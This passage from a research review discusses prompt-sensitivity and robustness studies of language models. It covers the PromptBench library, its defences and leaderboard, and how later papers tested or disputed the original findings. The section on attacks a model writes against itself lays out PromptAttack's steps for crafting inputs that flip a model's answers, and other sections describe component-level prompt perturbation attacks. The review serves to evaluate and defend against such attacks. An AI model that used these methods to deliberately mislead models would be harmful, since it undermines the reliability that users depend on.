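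An ordinary spelling checker is less reliable. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o scramble or replace letters in questions, then ran a dictionary-based checker on them before GPT-3.5-Turbo answered. The checker raised accuracy in five of six comparisons, for example from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of arithmetic problems, but lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% on another set, SingleEq. Mu and colleagues explain that such a checker doesn't use context and can replace a specialist term with an unrelated dictionary word.

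On the same SingleEq problems, accuracy rose to 94.7% when a language model corrected each question before it was answered, close to the 95.7% for questions without errors. Asking the model to correct and answer the question in one step lowered accuracy to 83.7%. These tests altered the questions, but a checker would have similar trouble with instructions. It could probably fix "Qetermine", but would find no spelling mistake in "calculate the address" or "and true is true".

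Zhu and colleagues proposed combining several models, but later tests of ensembles have mostly combined several wordings for one model. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, voting reduced the average PDR by a third. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (*When Punctuation Matters*, 2025) averaged a model's label probabilities over several prompt formats that differed in details such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters. Across 52 tasks, this significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst format for four of eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could spoil the average.

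Batch calibration worked better in the same comparison. It corrects a model's bias towards particular labels by subtracting each label's average score over a batch of samples. It narrowed the gap for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all of them, with almost no extra computation. But it relies on the labels being roughly balanced, and its performance dropped more than that of the other methods when 90% of the samples had the same label.

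Results also depended heavily on how researchers read the model's answer. When Seleznyov and colleagues let Gemma 2 9B write its answers freely, its accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across formats. When they instead chose the permitted label the model gave the highest probability, average accuracy rose to 66% and the standard deviation fell to 1.5 points. Much of this model's apparent sensitivity to format therefore came from how it expressed its answers. The same may be true of some models in PromptRobust, such as Vicuna, which often seems to have given no usable label.

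The evidence on training is mixed. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on varied formats, which raised accuracy considerably but narrowed the gap between formats for only one model in eight. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets with several wordings of each instruction, then tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. This generally worked better than training on a single wording, and the smaller models gained most. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score with the worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer.

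The best method overall, and one of the simplest, was to use only one wording in each batch of training data. When a batch mixed wordings of the same example, the different wordings pulled 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Two more elaborate methods, which reward consistent answers or similar internal representations, rarely did better. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance. All the wordings were well formed, so the experiment does not test the proposal to train on low-quality text.

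Another approach is to search for a sturdier prompt without changing the model. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) introduces a method that favours candidate prompts whose close paraphrases also score well. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, had a language model improve prompts using samples that contained typos, synonyms and other changes. Their prompts clearly beat the alternatives on summaries. On six classification datasets, their prompts averaged 73.2%, compared with 72.9% for handwritten prompts and 72.3% for prompts produced by giving the language model all the altered samples at once.

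## How later research used, tested and disputed the study

In December 2023, half a year after the study first appeared, Kaijie Zhu and four colleagues presented a Python library for evaluating language models and called it PromptBench, the study's original name. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) described the library in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In a footnote, they say they decided to keep the name and "heavily extend that project", so "PromptBench" in a later paper can mean either the study or the software.

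The library covers 12 tasks and 22 datasets. It includes all seven prompt attacks, the ready-made adversarial prompts and some word-correction tools for testing defences. Zhu and colleagues also added six techniques for writing better prompts and a way to generate new test questions that cannot have been in a model's training data.

PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard*, one of the library's three leaderboards, ranks models by how well they withstand the prompt attacks. Researchers can submit results for other models, but in June 2026 it still listed only the study's six, with the same average scores as in the paper.

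Zhu and colleagues promised that the library would be "continuously supported". Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed it as active in May 2025, but Microsoft has since moved it to a collection of read-only projects that it keeps "for historical interest or community forking". It was last updated there on 20 February 2026. Anyone can still copy the code and run the attacks on a newer model.

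### What other papers cite the study for

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 91 citations of the study by June 2026. The true number is probably higher, because Crossref counts only references that publishers have registered. Three of the papers that build on this line of work describe the study loosely.

In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) write that Zhu and colleagues found adversarial instructions using open models and transferred them to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. That describes only the transfer test. In the 2024 text of the study, the main search for adversarial instructions ran on ChatGPT itself. Xu and colleagues also list the study among prompt injection attacks, although Zhu and colleagues had expressly distinguished it from them.

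Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, cite Zhu and colleagues as part of the evidence that "even minor variations in prompt phrasing" can greatly reduce performance. This is accurate, but it omits that Zhu and colleagues kept only the most harmful variations their search found. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SelfPrompt*, cite the study as an example of research on adversarial attacks and make no claim about its results.

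### Attacks that a model writes against itself

Xu and colleagues proposed PromptAttack, in which the model under test writes the alteration. This takes much less computation than a word-by-word search. The attack changes the samples but not the instructions, so it extends the study's methods without repeating its experiment.

1. The program shows the model a sample and its correct label, such as a film review and the word "negative".
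2. It asks the model for a new version that keeps the meaning but that the model would label differently.
3. It adds one of nine editing instructions, such as changing at most two letters, replacing at most two words with synonyms or paraphrasing the sentence.
4. An automatic filter discards versions that stray too far from the original. For edits to letters and words, it allows changes to at most 15% of the words.
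5. In the stronger form of the attack, the program tries all nine instructions and keeps a version that fools the model, if there is one.

In one example, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on a hostile review from negative to positive when the attack added ":)" at the end.

Xu and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. In the performance drop rate (PDR), by contrast, newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 samples right, and an alteration makes ten of those answers wrong and corrects ten others, the PDR is zero but the attack success rate is 12.5%.

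The table shows average success rates on tests from GLUE. Other researchers had made AdvGLUE and its later version, AdvGLUE++, with different models.

| Model attacked | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack | PromptAttack with examples of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.6% | 9.8% | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.8% | 10.4% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.5% | 6.6% | 42.5% | 48.3% |

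PromptAttack has an advantage in this comparison because it makes nine attempts at each sample on the model it is attacking. The result fits the weak transfer that Zhu and colleagues found.

Xu and colleagues also used the study's four types of instruction, and their results support only some of its conclusions. Including worked examples in the instructions made GPT-3.5 less vulnerable to attack, as in PromptRobust, but made Llama 2 more vulnerable. Giving the model a role consistently lowered the attack's success rate, although it had made almost no difference in PromptRobust. The larger of the two Llama 2 models was also more vulnerable, another exception to the idea that larger models are more robust.

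SelfPrompt applies the same idea to factual knowledge. Pei and colleagues start with a database entry such as "Alan Turing, field of work, logic", and may replace the person, subject or relation with a wrong one. They turn the entry into a sentence, and the model has to say whether it is true or what kind of error it contains. The model then rewrites the sentence to mislead itself, and a filter removes rewrites that are not fluent or that change the meaning.

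The accuracy losses were mostly small. On general facts, Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 58.9% in the basic version of the test. However, Pei and colleagues rank the models with a formula that rewards low accuracy before the attack:

robustness = sin( π/2 × accuracy after × (1 − (accuracy before)^1.7 ÷ 1.7) )

A model that answered everything correctly before and after the attack would score 0.60 by this formula. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.63, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to trust.

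The accuracies are more useful. Calculated from the published scores, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58% to about 43% on this test, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 60%. Pei and colleagues suggest that the smaller model benefited from its later release. Another possibility is that GPT-4o writes more misleading sentences and so faces a harder test, since each model writes its own.

### Which part of the prompt matters

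Zheng and colleagues returned to altering instructions. They divided prompts into five parts: the role, the directive (what to do), additional information, the output format and the examples. They then altered one part at a time by inserting stray characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or deleting the whole part.

They ran these attacks and PromptRobust's on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models. Their method succeeded more often on all four datasets. On biomedical questions, for example, its success rate averaged 64% across the models, compared with 47% for PromptRobust's attacks.

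These rates are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because Zheng and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the model would have got that sample wrong anyway. Their control group, in which the edits left the five parts alone, shows how much this affects the rates. The table gives GPT-4o's failure rates, with the four milder kinds of edit averaged.

| Part altered | Biomedical questions, edited | Biomedical questions, part deleted | Translation, edited | Translation, part deleted |
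|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 43.6% | 42.5% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| Directive | 54.4% | 77.5% | 65.3% | 99.5% |
| Additional information | 45.4% | 52.5% | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Output format | 46.1% | 47.0% | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| Examples | 44.6% | 46.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| None (control) | 44.8% | 52.5% | 59.8% | 69.5% |

Only changes to the directive clearly caused more failures than the control. Editing any other part produced about as many failures as the control, although Zheng and colleagues write that the control had the lowest rates. The 99.5% rate for translation is unsurprising, because a model will seldom translate without being asked. Deleting the directive changes the task, so it doesn't test robustness in the sense that Zhu and colleagues intended.

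Given this control, the experiment also provides no good evidence that PromptRobust's original attacks still harmed GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 on the biomedical questions. GPT-4o failed 42% of the time on average under those attacks and 44% under the most successful one. Claude 3.7 failed 45% and 47% of the time, less often than in its control group.

Another weakness is the filter that Zheng and colleagues used to strengthen their attack. They say it ensures plausible language, but it keeps the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity rose most. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so the filter selects the strangest prompts. The figures in the table come from the unfiltered versions.

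### Whether rigid scoring exaggerated the damage

A more basic objection is that many apparent failures are correct answers in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) by scoring the same models in two ways. They criticized studies such as *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, but PromptRobust used similarly rigid scoring.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, giving each prompt in twelve ordinary wordings. They first scored the answers by conventional methods. For multiple-choice questions, they checked which option the model gave the highest probability. For questions about stories, they counted the words an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years". They then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written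 answer meant the same as the correct one.

The choice of scoring strongly affected Gemma 2 9B's results on school science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the judged range as 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small, though 1.7 points would fit.) The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the judge, with an average correlation between wordings of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

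Three students checked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. The conventional program also worked on mathematics problems, where its rules recognise equivalent expressions. Both methods found little sensitivity to changes in the prompt on those problems.

Scoring Gemma 2 9B by its most probable label gave steady results in Seleznyov and colleagues' tests but erratic ones in Hua and colleagues'. The prompts may explain the difference. Hua and colleagues' wordings switched between lettered and numbered options, and some asked for a full sentence such as "I have chosen option", so a method that checks only for a bare label can easily miss the answer.

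### Which of PromptRobust's results this affects

The objection applies most directly to Llama 2 and Vicuna, whose answers often seem to have lacked a usable label. Hua and colleagues also tested an older chat version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was 37% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and 56% with the judge, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

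PromptRobust's paraphrase attack kept the worst of sixty wordings. If scores follow a bell curve, that wording will score about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. By this rough calculation, it would score 32 points below an average of 37% with conventional scoring, but only 4 points below an average of 56% with the judge. In PromptRobust, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 lost 66% of its score under this attack. The calculation cannot correct that figure because it uses a different model and different tasks, but it shows that scoring alone could make a minor weakness look like a near-total failure.

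The reading comprehension results, which include GPT-4's largest average loss, are also open to this objection because they depend on overlap with the reference answer.

Some answers would still be wrong under better, more lenient scoring, such as "None of the above choices" in response to a request to label a review positive or negative. Hua and colleagues also used only well-formed wordings that they had not chosen for lowering performance, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of misspellings or wrong synonyms.

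There is also disagreement about what should count as a failure. An unexpected format hardly matters when a person reads the answer, but if software searches for the word "negative" and finds a paragraph instead, the system has failed even though the model understood the review. PromptRobust's scoring is closer to the software case, so it would be fair to read its scores as measuring whether models follow instructions reliably as well as whether they understand the task.

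### Evidence that sensitivity persists

Hua and colleagues' own hand-checked answers are some of the best evidence against dismissing prompt sensitivity. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the twelve wordings and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as a sign of stability. That holds for average accuracy, because the gains and losses largely cancel out, but not for someone who asks a question only once. The figure for mathematics (32% of questions changed) partly reflects changes to the worked examples, which were altered along with the wording.

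Zheng and colleagues' programming task is a second piece of evidence, because GPT-4o judged whether the code was correct. The table compares failure rates for edits that changed the directive with failure rates in the control group.

| Model | Stray characters: control | Stray characters: directive | Rewriting: control | Rewriting: directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 50.5% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
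| Claude 3.7 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.0% | 51.5% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.0% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

All five models did worse when the edits affected the directive, by 5 to 14 points for stray characters and 4.5 to 11 points for rewriting. A 5-point difference in one model would mean little, but the consistency across models suggests a real effect. The effect is much smaller than the steep drops for Vicuna and Llama 2 in the original study.

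Other research on this side is more limited. *ProSA* (2024) extended the question to open-ended requests, including two benchmarks where a language model grades the replies, but cost restricted those tests to three versions of each prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a dataset of slightly reworded prompts for predicting which wordings will work. It reports that models can produce such variations but cannot predict which will work best.

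### How newer models cope

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and PromptBench's leaderboard has no results for models released after 2023. Of these experiments, Zheng and colleagues' comparison comes closest to rerunning the original attacks, but it includes no current frontier model.

The programming results suggest that typos modestly reduce the performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, although the tests inserted symbols into the middle of words, which is cruder than most human typos. Ordinary paraphrases barely affect average accuracy when a capable judge scores the answers. On the school science questions, the standard deviation across wordings was about 0.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7 for GPT-4o-mini.

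The evidence on irrelevant text is mostly indirect. Hua and colleagues put decorative sentences, such as "Channel your inner detective: examine the next question and present your findings," before questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4.1-mini's answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for 88% of the questions that the students checked. This suggests that the model could mostly ignore such padding, but questions too hard for it also count as consistent, and nobody had searched for the most harmful padding.
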